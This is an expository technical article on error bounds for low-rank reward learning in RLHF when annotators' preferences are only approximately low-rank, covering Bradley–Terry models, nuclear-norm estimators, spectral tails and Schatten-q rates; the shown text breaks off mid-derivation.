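# Error bounds for low-rank reward learning when annotators' preferences are not low-rank

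## Reward learning from many annotators and the low-rank assumption

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A reward model learns to give the preferred responses higher scores, and the language model then trains to produce responses that score well. Most RLHF systems fit a single reward model to everybody's choices. But people disagree about tone, length, politics and much else, and since 2024 a growing number of papers have fitted a separate reward function for each annotator.

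Learning a separate reward function for each annotator takes a lot of data, and each annotator supplies very little. The usual remedy is to assume that annotators differ in only a few ways, so that each person's reward function is a mixture of a few shared ones. The matrix of everyone's reward parameters then has low rank. Much of the theory assumes this is exactly true. *Collaboratively Learning Preferences from Ordinal Data* (Oh, Thekumparampil and Xu, 2018) studies the same structure in recommendation systems and remarks that approximate low rank is more realistic. It therefore matters whether the error guarantees still hold when the assumption is only approximately true, or false.

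### One user's comparisons

Suppose a user compares responses A and B to one prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is standard in RLHF, gives each response a hidden reward and sets the probability that the user picks A to

1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B))).

The user picks A 50% of the time if the two rewards are equal, 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2.

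In the linear version, a pretrained language model turns each prompt and response into a list of d numbers, the features, and the user's reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights form the user's reward vector θ. If x is the features of A minus the features of B, the probability that the user picks A is 1 / (1 + exp(−θ·x)). Fitting θ is then a logistic regression on feature differences (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The data only give information about differences in reward, since adding 10 to every reward changes no probability. If the compared responses never differ along some direction in feature space, no amount of data will show how much the user cares about that direction.

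The number of features is large. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 for Mistral 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

### The preference matrix and its singular values

Now take N users and write their true reward vectors as the rows of a matrix. This is the preference matrix Θ*, with N rows and d columns. Here is a made-up one with four users and four features. (Real features are internal activations of a network and have no such convenient names.)

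| | accuracy | length | formality | humour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| User 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| User 3 | 3 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| User 4 | 3 | −2 | −1 | 0.5 |

Everyone wants accuracy. Users 1 and 2 like long answers, while users 3 and 4 dislike them about as much. The users disagree less about formality and humour.

The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into layers of this kind, with layer j written as σj·uj·vjᵀ. The vector vj is a direction in feature space, such as a preference for length. The vector uj has one entry per user, giving the strength and sign of that user's preference. Both vectors have length 1, and the uj of different layers are perpendicular to each other, as are the vj. The singular value σj measures the layer's overall strength. Singular values are conventionally listed in decreasing order, and the number of them above zero is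 the rank. In the table, the four columns happen to be perpendicular, so each column gives one layer and its length is that layer's singular value. The singular values are therefore 6, 4, 2 and 1, and the rank is 4.

A rank-r model can include at most r layers. By the Eckart–Young theorem, keeping the r strongest layers of Θ* and dropping the rest gives the closest rank-r matrix to Θ*, measured by the sum of squared differences over all entries. With r = 2, users 1 and 2 both become (3, 2, 0, 0), and users 3 and 4 both become (3, −2, 0, 0). The dropped singular values, 2 and 1, are the spectral tail. Their sum, the tail sum, is 3. The sum of their squares, the tail energy, is 4 + 1 = 5. This equals the squared error of the truncated matrix, because each of the four users' vectors has a squared error of 1² + 0.5² = 1.25.

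The squares of all four singular values add up to 57, so the rank-2 matrix keeps 91% of the total. That is good enough for many purposes, but the rank-2 model can still be wrong about individual users. User 1 would pick a formal response over an otherwise identical one that is one unit less formal 73% of the time, while the model predicts 50%. This gap is approximation error, which more data will not fix because the model class excludes the true preferences. Estimation error, which comes from having finitely many noisy comparisons, does shrink with more data.

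The theorem's measure of closeness weights every entry equally. A reward model fitted to comparisons instead minimises its prediction loss on the responses people happened to compare, so the rank-r matrix it learns can differ from the truncated one.

### Three estimators

The pooled estimator ignores who made each comparison and fits a single reward vector, with d free parameters, to all the comparisons. In the table above, the average row is (3, 0, 0, 0), which describes a user indifferent to length, although all four users care about length a good deal. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models to individual raters, similarly criticizes the standard practice of pooling because it fits an average rater who matches no actual annotator.

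The loss matters even to a developer who wants a single policy for everyone. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which half of a population assigns responses A, B and C the rewards 1, ½ and 0, and the other half assigns them 0, ½ and 1. In the pooled comparisons, every pair comes out even, so the fitted reward cannot identify B as the compromise worth ½ to both halves. Noise may then lead to the choice of A or C, which gives half the people a reward of 0.

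At the other extreme, the per-user estimator fits a separate vector to each user's comparisons, without using data from other users. This requires Nd parameters in total.

The shared-subspace estimator lies between them. It fits all the vectors jointly and constrains them to one r-dimensional subspace, so the estimated matrix is a product W·B, where B holds r shared reward directions and W holds r weights for each user. These factors contain rd + Nr numbers, but r² of them are redundant, because any invertible r × r remixing of the directions can be undone in the weights without changing any user's reward. That leaves r(N + d − r) free parameters. The same redundancy limits how a fitted model can be interpreted. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that the data identify the subspace and each user's reward function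 but not the individual basis directions.

Eldagla and colleagues ran one of their experiments on 200 users of Community Alignment, a five-country preference dataset, with 4,096 features and a median of 225 comparisons per user. They tuned their model at rank 8.

| Estimator | Free parameters | N = 200, d = 4,096, r = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | d | 4,096 |
| Per-user | Nd | 819,200 |
| Shared-subspace | r(N + d − r) | 34,304 |

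Fitting a typical user in that sample separately would mean estimating 4,096 parameters from 225 comparisons. If the subspace is known, only 8 parameters have to be estimated for that user.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea, borrowed from collaborative ranking, into a practical system. In collaborative ranking, a recommender infers each customer's tastes from a few comparisons by assuming that the users-by-items matrix has low rank. A language model's items are all possible prompts and responses, far too many for a matrix, so *LoRe* replaces the r shared rows with r shared reward functions computed from a pretrained reward model's features. For a new user, it freezes those functions and fits only the weights.

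LoRe's assumption is slightly stronger than low rank, because it requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. Eldagla and colleagues observe that, with a single shared function, one user therefore cannot dislike what another likes. Allowing negative weights would make such disagreement possible.

### What the theory guarantees when the rank really is r

Zhong and colleagues treat the linear model exactly as set out above, with "parties" in place of users; a party can be one person or a stakeholder group. Each of the N parties supplies n comparisons, and each true reward vector lies in one r-dimensional subspace. The result concerns the squared error in predicted reward differences, averaged over a party's own comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every party at once, this error is at most a constant times

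(1/n) · ( r² + d·r²·log d / N + log(N/δ) ).

The r² term comes from learning a party's own weights. The middle term is the error from learning the subspace, divided among the N parties, and the logarithm appears because the bound covers all of them simultaneously. Fitting a party alone would give an error of order d/n.

If we ignore constants and set d = 4,096 and r = 8, the bracket is about 500 for 5,000 users, roughly an eighth of d. For 200 users the middle term alone is about 10,900, so the bound is worse than the one for separate fits. The estimator itself may not do worse, since an upper bound can be loose. But the bound guarantees a gain from sharing only when N is well above r²·log d, which may not hold with a few hundred annotators.

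The theorem needs three things besides the comparison model.

- The rank is exactly r. The bound has no term for a user whose vector sticks out of the subspace.
- The users' vectors spread across the whole subspace. This diversity assumption says that the strongest and the weakest of the r singular values are within a constant factor of each other. *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (2020) uses the same condition for linear regression. A direction that hardly anyone uses leaves little evidence in the data.
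- The comparisons vary in every direction of feature space, so that no part of θ is invisible.

The theorem also requires n to be well above d, meaning that each party must supply many more comparisons than there are features. This is the hardest condition to meet. The simulations by Zhong and colleagues satisfy it, with 24 features and at least 150 comparisons per party. At the same ratio, 4,096 features would require 25,600 comparisons per person. The theorem therefore applies when each user could already be fitted separately with some success and sharing data improves the result. It does not cover a user with fifty comparisons, which is the case that motivates the approach.

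Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, prove a similar result in a more general setting, where the map from d features down to r may be nonlinear. They bound how much less reward user i gets from the policy trained for them than from a target policy, such as the user's own optimal policy. The bound multiplies the estimation error by a concentrability coefficient, which is large when the comparison data cover the target policy's responses poorly. For a linear map, Park and colleagues count about dr + Nr parameters, compared with Nd for separate fits. Substituting dr + Nr into their bound gives the same r² and d·r²/N terms as before, up to logarithmic factors.

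The assumptions are also similar. The true reward functions must belong to the fitted class, and the users' weight vectors must be diverse, which Park and colleagues call critical for the improved rate. They also require the shared map to be unique up to rotation and the sample covariances to be close to the true ones. For linear features, this last condition requires on the order of d comparisons, so the dependence on d remains.

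Both papers prove minimax lower bounds of order √(r/n) on the reward that a policy loses, but their upper bounds for linear rewards are larger by a factor of at least √r. Zhong and colleagues connect this gap to an open problem in earlier work on multi-task learning.

*Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) represents each user by a description, such as age and education, instead of an identity. The reward is the product of the description, a rank-r matrix and the response features. If the description only identifies the user, the matrix is again Θ*. The bound on lost reward closely follows the parameter count. With n comparisons in total and descriptions of length m, it scales as √((m + d)r/n), compared with √(md/n) without the rank constraint.

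New users benefit most from a shared subspace. *Meta-learning of shared linear representations beyond well-specified linear regression* (2025) shows that once the subspace is known accurately enough, a new user needs only a number of samples comfortably above r. *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (2020) finds that, in linear regression, transfer clearly helps when r is much smaller than d and the ratio of samples used to estimate the subspace to samples from the new user is much larger than r². For r = 8, that means a ratio far above 64. Both results assume that the new user's vector lies in the subspace that the earlier users share.

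### Three ways the assumption fails

Real preference matrices can miss exact low rank in quite different ways.

**Many small extra directions.** Each user may follow the shared pattern and add a few quirks of their own, with different quirks for different people. The singular values drop sharply after the r-th and then trail off in a long, low tail. *Effects of Structural Allocation of Geometric Task Diversity in Linear Meta-Learning Models* (2025) studies this case for linear regression, with coefficient vectors that lie close to a shared subspace instead of exactly in it. (That paper uses "diversity" for the share of variance *outside* the subspace, nearly the reverse of the diversity assumption above. In the four-user table the share is 5/57, or 9%.)

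Once a bound includes a term for the tail, the choice between tail sum and tail energy matters. A hundred tail values of 0.1 and a single tail value of 1 both have an energy of 1, but the hundred values sum to 10. A long tail of small values can therefore look harmless or serious depending on which quantity the proof uses.

If people disagree in fifty ways, all about equally strong, the singular-value spectrum is flat. A rank-10 model then keeps about 20% of the energy, a rank-11 model keeps about 22%, and no rank stands out. The singular-value gap, the distance between the last value kept and the first one dropped, is close to zero. When it is exactly zero, the best rank-r approximation is not unique, so two equally good subspaces can fit different users well.

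A low-rank model can be badly wrong about a few users who differ from everyone else. If 99 users have the reward vector (3, 0) and one has (0, 3), the singular values are about 29.8 and 3. A rank-1 model keeps 99% of the energy and reproduces the 99 users' vectors perfectly, but it assigns the last user (0, 0), which means it predicts that this user is indifferent between all responses. That user would pick a response one unit better on the second feature 95% of the time, while the model predicts 50%.

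### Average error and single-user error

In that last case, the squared error averaged over the hundred users is 0.09, but it is 9 for the one user who differs from the rest and 0 for everyone else.

This difference between users can't be seen in the spectrum. Suppose instead that all hundred users have a 3 in the first column, and that in the second column half have 0.3 and the other half −0.3. The second singular value is again 3, and the tail sum, tail energy and average error of 0.09 are also the same, but no user is off by more than 0.3. The two populations differ in the vector uj, which records how much of the dropped direction each user has, and a bound written only in singular values does not include this vector.

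Average error is easier to bound than each user's error. For users who each rank k randomly chosen items out of M, Oh and colleagues bound the average squared error over all entries of the users-by-items reward matrix. If the matrix has rank at most r, the total number of samples, N·k, has to grow only like the number of free parameters, r(N + M), up to logarithms. The bound needs no diversity assumption, and k can be far below M. However, the bound on the root-mean-square error contains a factor of e^(6α), where α is the range of the rewards. At α = 5, the value used in their simulations, that factor is about ten trillion. Oh and colleagues regard it as a weakness of the proof, since the simulated error grows at most linearly in α. A small average error can also hide a large error for one user. If one user in a hundred has an error of 9 and the rest have none, the average is only 0.09.

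Zhong and colleagues first bound the summed error over all parties. They then use the diversity assumption, that the parties' vectors are spread out, to show that the estimated subspace is close to the true one, which limits each party's error separately. The second step fails for the population with one dissenter. Its matrix has rank exactly 2, so a rank-2 model has no approximation error, but the ratio of the matrix's two singular values is about 10 and grows like the square root of N as more people join the majority. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the dissenter's direction, even though the rank is right.

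Liu and colleagues consider the central statistical problem of learning from annotators who disagree to be the choice of target: an average, a subgroup or a single person. A developer who wants to serve the typical user well can use average-error bounds and fairly few comparisons per person. A guarantee for each user requires more data and stronger assumptions, and those assumptions are least likely to hold for the users who most need the guarantee.

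## How the discarded part of the spectrum enters the error bound

The guarantees of Zhong and colleagues and of Park and colleagues can't show how much a small misfit costs. An older line of work on matrix estimation has a term for it. Its estimator does not fix the rank in advance. It picks the matrix Θ that minimises

L(Θ) + λ·S(Θ),

where L(Θ) is the average negative log-likelihood of the n comparisons in the data, S(Θ) is the nuclear norm (the sum of Θ's singular values), and λ is a penalty weight. A penalty on the rank itself would be more direct, but minimising it is a notoriously hard computational problem. The nuclear norm is convex, so standard algorithms can find the minimum.

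The nuclear-norm penalty removes directions with small singular values. *Nuclear-Norm Penalization and Optimal Rates for Noisy Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (Koltchinskii, Lounici and Tsybakov, 2010) shows this for squared loss and uniformly sampled matrix entries, where the estimate has an explicit form. The estimate lowers each singular value of a rescaled data matrix by the same amount and sets any that would turn negative to zero. With a reduction of 1.5, singular values of 6, 4, 2 and 1 become 4.5, 2.5, 0.5 and 0.

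Most of this work comes from recommendation systems, so Θ has a row for each of N users and a column for each of M items, and each entry is that user's reward for that item. The algebra below is the same if the columns are features.

### From the objective to a bound

Let Θ̂ be the estimate and Δ = Θ̂ − Θ* its error. ‖Δ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Δ, and ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of A and B.

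The argument starts by comparing the objective at the estimate and at the truth. The estimate minimises the objective, so its value there is no higher than at Θ*. Let G be the gradient of L at Θ*. Subtracting ⟨G, Δ⟩ from both sides and rearranging gives

L(Θ̂) − L(Θ*) − ⟨G, Δ⟩ ≤ −⟨G, Δ⟩ + λ·(S(Θ*) − S(Θ̂)).

The left side measures how much the loss curves upwards between the truth and the estimate, and the right side contains the noise and the penalty.

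G is pure noise, because each comparison contributes the difference between the true choice probability and the actual choice, which averages to zero. The inequality −⟨G, Δ⟩ ≤ ‖G‖op·S(Δ) limits its effect, where the operator norm ‖G‖op is the largest singular value of G. This value is fairly small because the noise spreads over many directions. If λ is at least 2‖G‖op, the noise term is at most ½λ·S(Δ). The penalty term is at most λ·S(Δ) by the triangle inequality, so the right side is at most 1.5λ·S(Δ).

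The third step shows that the error is itself close to low rank. Call the r strongest layers of Θ* the head and the rest the tail, and let T be the tail sum. Split Δ into Δ′ + Δ″, where the rows and columns of Δ″ are perpendicular to all the directions in the head. The remainder Δ′ has rank at most 2r. Since the head and Δ″ have no direction in common, their nuclear norms simply add. The estimate equals head + Δ″ + tail + Δ′, so

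S(Θ̂) ≥ S(head) + S(Δ″) − T − S(Δ′) = S(Θ*) + S(Δ″) − S(Δ′) − 2T.

The tail contributes two T terms. One allows for the tail cancelling part of the rest, and the other appears because S(head) is T smaller than S(Θ*).

An estimate with a large Δ″ therefore has a larger nuclear norm than the truth, and the noise can justify only a limited increase. Because L is convex, the left side of the first inequality is never negative, and so S(Θ̂) − S(Θ*) is at most ½S(Δ). Putting the two together gives S(Δ″) ≤ 3S(Δ′) + 4T. A matrix of rank 2r has a nuclear norm of at most √(2r) times the square root of its summed squared entries, so

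S(Δ) ≤ 4√(2r)·‖Δ‖ + 4T.

Finally, suppose that the loss has enough curvature in the relevant directions for the left side of the first inequality to be at least κ‖Δ‖², for some κ > 0. Then

κ‖Δ‖² ≤ 6λ·( √(2r)·‖Δ‖ + T ).

The larger of the two terms in the bracket is at least half their sum, so ‖Δ‖ is at most the larger of 17λ√r/κ and √(12λT/κ). *Estimation of (near) low-rank matrices with noise and high-dimensional scaling* (Negahban and Wainwright, 2009) proves this result for squared loss, with the constants 32 and 16 in place of 17 and 12.

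The product λT is the part of the true matrix's penalty that comes from its tail. An estimate without the tail avoids that part, so it can fit the data slightly worse and still match the true matrix on the penalized objective. This allowance grows with λ, so setting λ far above the noise level is not a safe choice, at least according to the bound. In simulations by Oh and colleagues, the error barely changed as λ varied over a 256-fold range, but their matrices had rank exactly 3 and therefore no tail.

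The rank r appears only in the proof, not in the estimator. The bound holds for every r at once, so it holds for the best r even if the analyst doesn't know which r that is. The papers call the T term approximation error, but unlike the approximation error of a fixed-rank model, it goes to zero as n grows, because λ can fall roughly like 1/√n and the term shrinks with λ. A system such as *LoRe*, which fixes the number of shared reward functions, can't recover the discarded directions however much data it gets.

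### Why the curvature condition has to be restricted

The last step would fail if κ‖Δ‖² had to bound the curvature from below for every possible Δ. A matrix of a thousand users and a thousand items has a million entries, and there are usually far fewer comparisons. If nobody asked user 7 about item 12, changing that entry doesn't affect the loss, so the curvature in that direction is zero.

The third step shows that Δ is nearly low-rank, so the loss has to curve only along such matrices. This condition is called restricted strong convexity. *A Unified Framework for High-Dimensional Analysis of M-Estimators with Decomposable Regularizers* (2010) identifies it as one of two properties behind a family of such proofs. The other is decomposability, which for the nuclear norm means that the norm of the head plus Δ″ equals the sum of their norms.

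Being close to low rank does not guarantee that a matrix can be recovered from a sample of its entries. A matrix that is zero except for one entry has rank 1, but a random sample will probably miss that entry. Negahban and Wainwright (2010), in *Restricted strong convexity and weighted matrix completion*, therefore also limit how "spiky" a matrix can be, meaning how large its biggest entry is relative to its overall size. The proofs for comparisons similarly cap the size of every reward.

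Lu and Negahban (2014), in *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization*, study the case of pairwise choices. They consider matrices Δ whose entries are bounded and whose nuclear norm is small compared with ‖Δ‖². With high probability, every such matrix has an average squared reward difference over the sampled comparisons of at least ‖Δ‖²/3 in their scaling. If the error matrix is outside this set, then ‖Δ‖² is smaller than a multiple of S(Δ), an inequality that already has the form needed for the final bound.

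For features, the condition is harder to satisfy with little data. The nearest case in Negahban and Wainwright's 2009 paper is linear regression with many outputs, where each output corresponds to a user. They obtain the curvature by assuming at least as many observations per output as there are features, which is the same obstacle as in Zhong and colleagues' theorem.

### Rankings

Oh and colleagues apply the argument to rankings. Their multinomial logit model extends Bradley–Terry to more than two items. Each user ranks k items by picking a favourite from the whole set, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the rewards, then picking a favourite from those left, and so on.

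Write m for the average of N and M, and α for the largest difference between two rewards of the same user. With probability at least 1 − 2/m³, for every r,

‖Δ‖²/(NM) ≤ 288·c₀·e^(4α)·λ₀·( √(2r)·‖Δ‖ + T ),

where λ₀ = e^(2α)·√( (N·log m + M·log² m) / (k·N²·M) ).

The theorem has these conditions:

- The k items are a uniform random draw with replacement for each user. An item that comes up twice counts as two items with equal rewards.
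- k is at least 24 and at most log m times the smaller of N² and (N² + M²)/(2N).
- The penalty λ lies between 32λ₀ and c₀λ₀, where c₀ is a constant above 32. Setting it this way requires knowing α.
- α stays bounded as the numbers of users and items grow, and the estimator searches only among matrices with no entry above α in size.

The theorem requires k to be at least 24 because one step in the proof needs 7 − 8/k to be at least 20/3. This minimum has no statistical meaning, but it excludes annotators who choose between two responses, for whom k = 2.

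*Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (Negahban, Oh and colleagues, 2017) later restated the result in a weaker form, but the tail still enters the bound in the same way. The constant rose from 32 to 480, λ₀ has further logarithmic factors, and k has another upper limit.

### Pairwise comparisons

Lu and Negahban prove a bound for true pairwise data. Each observation is one random user's choice between two random items. They scale the matrix so that ‖Θ*‖ is at most 1, and assume that n is less than m²·log m. If a is the largest reward in absolute value before this scaling, then with probability at least 1 − 2/m²,

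‖Δ‖ ≤ c · max(a, 1/ψ(2a)) · max{ √(r·m·log m / n), ( √(r·m·log m / n)·T )^½ }.

The function ψ measures the curvature of the logistic loss. The tail sum is under a square root because this is a bound on ‖Δ‖, whereas the derivation above bounds ‖Δ‖². The r beside T does not come from the derivation and makes the bound looser than necessary, though still correct.

Their simulations, with 100 to 250 users and as many items, support the dependence on n. When the rank is exactly 4, the error curves for different matrix sizes nearly coincide once the sample size is divided by r·m·log m. But the proof has a factor of 1,024, and 1/ψ is at least 4. Guessing that every user is indifferent between all items gives an error of at most 1 in this scaling. Given the cap on n, the bound can fall below 1 only if m is above about 17 million. The bound describes how the error scales, but its constants are too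 large for calculating how many annotators to hire.

Negahban and colleagues drop the assumption that all pairs are equally likely. In their motivating example, a shop sells cars and phones, and customers compare cars with cars and phones with phones but never a car with a phone. RLHF data have this structure too, since annotators compare responses to the same prompt. The bound uses a matrix K, the graph Laplacian, built from the probabilities with which each pair comes up:

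‖ΔK^½‖²/N ≤ 36λ·(a + 1/ψ(2a))·( √(2r)·‖ΔK^½‖ + tail sum of Θ*K^½ ).

The left side is half the average squared error in the predicted reward difference, for a random user and a random comparison. The tail on the right is now computed from the weighted matrix Θ*K^½. Users may disagree in many ways about responses that are rarely compared with each other, but this adds little to the bound. A small weighted tail is therefore little evidence of how well the model predicts choices between such pairs.

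In practice K is unknown. When Negahban and colleagues replaced it with observed frequencies in simulations, the error hardly changed. Their theorem also has an upper limit on n. They suspect this limit is a by-product of the proof, since the simulated error keeps falling when n exceeds it.

### The effect of the reward range

In all three results for choices, a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards multiplies both the estimation term and the tail. The factor comes from the curvature of the logistic loss. At a reward difference of x, that curvature is ψ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)², which is the probability of one choice times the probability of the other.

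| Reward difference | Probability of the likelier choice | Curvature ψ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 |

If a user picks A over B 99.9% of the time, we learn very little from their answer about whether the reward difference is 7 or 9. Lu and Negahban compare this to estimating the bias of a coin that nearly always lands heads.

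The bound is looser for rankings because the proof by Oh and colleagues loses a factor of e^(2α) three times. Two of these losses come from the curvature, because choice probabilities can be very uneven and because few stages of the ranking may compare a strongly disliked item with a rival that is chosen early. The third comes from the bound on the noise. Together they give the factor of e^(6α) mentioned earlier. This factor multiplies the tail term in the bound on the squared error, so the tail's contribution to the root-mean-square error grows as e^(3α), which is about 3.3 million at α = 5.

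The bounds in the pairwise theorems include only one such factor, 1/ψ(2a). Each user's rewards sum to zero, so a reward range of 5 puts a between 2.5 and 5 and the factor between about 150 and 22,000.

The 2010 theorem by Negahban and Wainwright makes a useful comparison. There the data are noisy readings of individual entries, like star ratings, and the loss is squared error. The bound has the same form as before,

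‖Δ‖² ≤ c·a*·λ*·( √r·‖Δ‖ + T ),

where a* caps the spikiness of the matrix and λ* is the larger of λ and √(m·log m/n). (The formula is for uniform sampling. With uneven sampling, as in the pairwise case, T comes from a reweighted matrix.) Here the cap on large entries is a plain factor with no exponential. Squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, so a large reward is no harder to learn than a small one. The exponential in the other theorems is a consequence of observing choices.

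It is unclear how much of the bound's growth with the reward range reflects growth in the actual error. Each proof treats every comparison as if it were as lopsided as possible, while most real comparisons are closer, which would fit the roughly linear growth in the simulations. Lower bounds don't settle the question. The one that Negahban and colleagues prove for pairwise data shrinks as e^(−a) as the rewards grow, and at a = 5 their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 3 million from the dependence on a alone. When these papers describe their estimators as minimax optimal up to logarithms, they are treating the reward range as a constant.

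### Tail energy in place of tail sum

Koltchinskii and colleagues obtain a different tail term. They too study noisy readings of matrix entries, sampled uniformly, and use squared loss with a nuclear-norm penalty. With high probability,

‖Δ‖² ≤ min over all matrices A of ( ‖A − Θ*‖² + t²·rank(A) ).

Here t is a threshold that depends on the noise, the size of the entries and the amount of data, and it falls like 1/√n. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best A of rank r is Θ* without its tail, so ‖A − Θ*‖² is the tail energy. The bound is an oracle inequality because the estimator does nearly as well as someone who knows Θ* and picks the best compromise between rank and fit. It is sharp because the tail energy has coefficient 1.

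To compare the two kinds of bound, set t = λ/κ in the earlier derivation and ignore constants. The squared error is then at most

- r·t² + t × tail sum, in the first form
- r·t² + tail energy, in the second.

Keeping a direction costs t² in both. The next table applies this to the two equal-energy tails from the previous section.

| Tail | t | Cost of keeping it | Cost of dropping it, by tail sum | Cost of dropping it, by tail energy |
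|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 values of 0.1 | 0.5 | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| 100 values of 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One value of 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| One value of 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

The tail-sum form is smaller in the second and fourth rows, where the dropped values are larger than t. But in those rows it is cheaper still to keep the directions. Once r is chosen well for each form, the tail-energy bound is the smaller one, apart from constants. A dropped singular value σ below the threshold costs σ² in one and tσ in the other, so the tail-sum bound is t/σ times as large for that direction. The gap is widest for a long tail of very small values, which is what many users with minor quirks of their own would produce. (The rates that follow from choosing r in this way are a subject for the next section.)

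The forms differ because the proofs compare the estimate with different matrices. The first proof compares it with Θ*, which has a tail and pays a penalty of λT for it. Koltchinskii and colleagues compare it with a low-rank matrix A, which has no tail to pay for. They can do this because of an identity for squared distances:

2⟨Θ̂ − Θ*, Θ̂ − A⟩ = ‖Θ̂ − Θ*‖² + ‖Θ̂ − A‖² − ‖A − Θ*‖².

The minimising property of Θ̂ limits the left side to b·‖Θ̂ − A‖, where b is proportional to t√r. Writing x for ‖Θ̂ − A‖ and moving terms across gives

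‖Θ̂ − Θ*‖² ≤ ‖A − Θ*‖² + bx − x².

For every x, bx − x² is at most b²/4, a multiple of r·t². The distance from A to the truth keeps its coefficient of 1 in the bound.

### Why the sharper bound does not carry over to choices

The inequality by Koltchinskii and colleagues requires the average observation to be linear in the unknown matrix. A star rating can satisfy this, but a choice between two responses does not, because its average is a probability, and the logistic function makes that probability nonlinear in the rewards. The identity above is also specific to squared distance and has no exact equivalent for the logistic likelihood.

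One could code the choices as 0 and 1 and use squared loss anyway. The theorem allows bounded observations, so it would apply to the matrix of choice probabilities, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. But that matrix can have a quite different spectrum from the rewards, so a short tail in the rewards does not guarantee a short tail in the probabilities. Suppose there is a single feature, two users with weights 1 and 2, and two comparisons with feature differences of 1 and 2. The reward differences are (1, 2) for the first user and (2, 4) for the second, which form a matrix of rank 1. The choice probabilities are (0.731, 0.881) and (0.881, 0.982), which form a matrix of rank 2.

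The second condition is that the analyst knows the distribution the observations come from, because the estimator uses it in place of a sample average. In RLHF, this distribution depends on which prompts people write, which responses a model generates and which pairs an annotator sees. Nobody knows it exactly, but this condition is easier to get around than the first. Koltchinskii and colleagues also treat the case where the compared items are fixed in advance and the estimator becomes ordinary penalised least squares. A second theorem gives a sharp inequality for that case under a restricted curvature condition, but it still requires squared loss.

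None of this rules out a tail-energy bound for Bradley–Terry data. The theorems for choice data give bounds only in terms of the tail sum, so they may greatly overstate the error from using a low-rank model when a population has many faint, idiosyncratic preferences.

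## Error rates when singular values decay gradually or not at all

Up to constants, the squared error of the nuclear-norm estimator is at most r·t² + t·T for every r, where t = λ/κ and T is the sum of the singular values after the r-th. As the number of comparisons n grows, t can fall like 1/√n. If the rank is exactly r, T is zero and the bound falls like 1/n. If the singular values decay gradually, the r that gives the smallest bound changes with n, and how fast the bound falls depends on how fast the singular values decay.

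### Schatten-q balls

One common way to measure the taper is to choose a number q between 0 and 1 and add up the q-th powers of the singular values. The Schatten-q ball of size ρ is the set of matrices for which

σ1^q + σ2^q + σ3^q + … ≤ ρ.

At q = 1 the left side is the nuclear norm. At q = 0 every nonzero singular value counts as 1, however small, so the left side is the rank. The next table gives the sum for the four-user matrix from the first section and for two tails with equal energy.

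| Singular values | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4, 2, 1 | 13 | 6.9 | 4 |
| One value of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 values of 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 | 100 |

Many small singular values add more to the sum when q is smaller. So a matrix with a small sum at a small q must have most of its strength in a few directions, though it can still have full rank.

The inequality also limits each singular value. The first j values are all at least σj, so j·σj^q is at most ρ, and σj is at most (ρ/j)^(1/q). With q = 0.5, this bound is ρ²/j², so the singular values must fall at least as fast as 1/j². *Poisson Matrix Recovery and Completion* (2015), which deals with matrices observed through random counts, describes nearly low-rank matrices in the same way, with a smaller q meaning faster decay and fewer singular values left after the small ones are set to zero.

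### From a threshold to a rate

Keeping a direction adds t² to the bound, and dropping one with singular value σ adds tσ, so keeping exactly the directions whose singular values exceed t minimizes the bound.

The ball limits both costs:

- Each kept value is above t, so it uses up more than t^q of the budget ρ. There are therefore at most ρ·t^(−q) of them, and together they cost at most ρ·t^(2−q).
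- For a dropped value, σ/t is at most 1, and raising such a number to a power q ≤ 1 can't make it smaller. So σ/t ≤ (σ/t)^q. Summing over the dropped values gives T ≤ ρ·t^(1−q), and they also cost at most ρ·t^(2−q).

The kept and dropped directions share a single budget, so even the total is at most ρ·t^(2−q). If the curvature is a fixed constant, the squared error is thus of order ρ·λ^(2−q). Since t² falls like 1/n, the error falls like

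n^−(1 − q/2).

The rate is 1/n at q = 0 and 1/√n at q = 1, which Koltchinskii and colleagues call the fast rate and the slow rate. Intermediate values of q give rates between these two.

Negahban and Wainwright (2009) give this argument and call ρ·λ^(−q) the effective rank (for constant curvature). It increases with the amount of data because lower noise makes weaker directions worth estimating. The estimator requires only a penalty weight matched to the noise, and this weight does not depend on q or ρ.

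Every matrix belongs to many balls, and the most useful one depends on the amount of data. For the hundred values of 0.1, the bound is 10t with q = 1 and 100t² with q = 0. The first is smaller when t is above 0.1, and the second when t is below it. So q describes the decay over the range of singular values that can be resolved with the available data, rather than a fixed property of the population like the rank.

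### The rate for rankings and pairwise choices

Oh and colleagues carry out this calculation for users who each rank k of M items. With m again the average of N and M, and α the largest reward difference for one user, their Corollary 3.2 bounds the root-mean-square error over all entries of the reward matrix:

√(‖Δ‖²/(NM)) ≤ 2·√(ρ/(NM)) · A^((2−q)/2),

where A = 288√2·c₀·e^(6α)·√( NM·(N·log m + M·log² m) / (kN) ).

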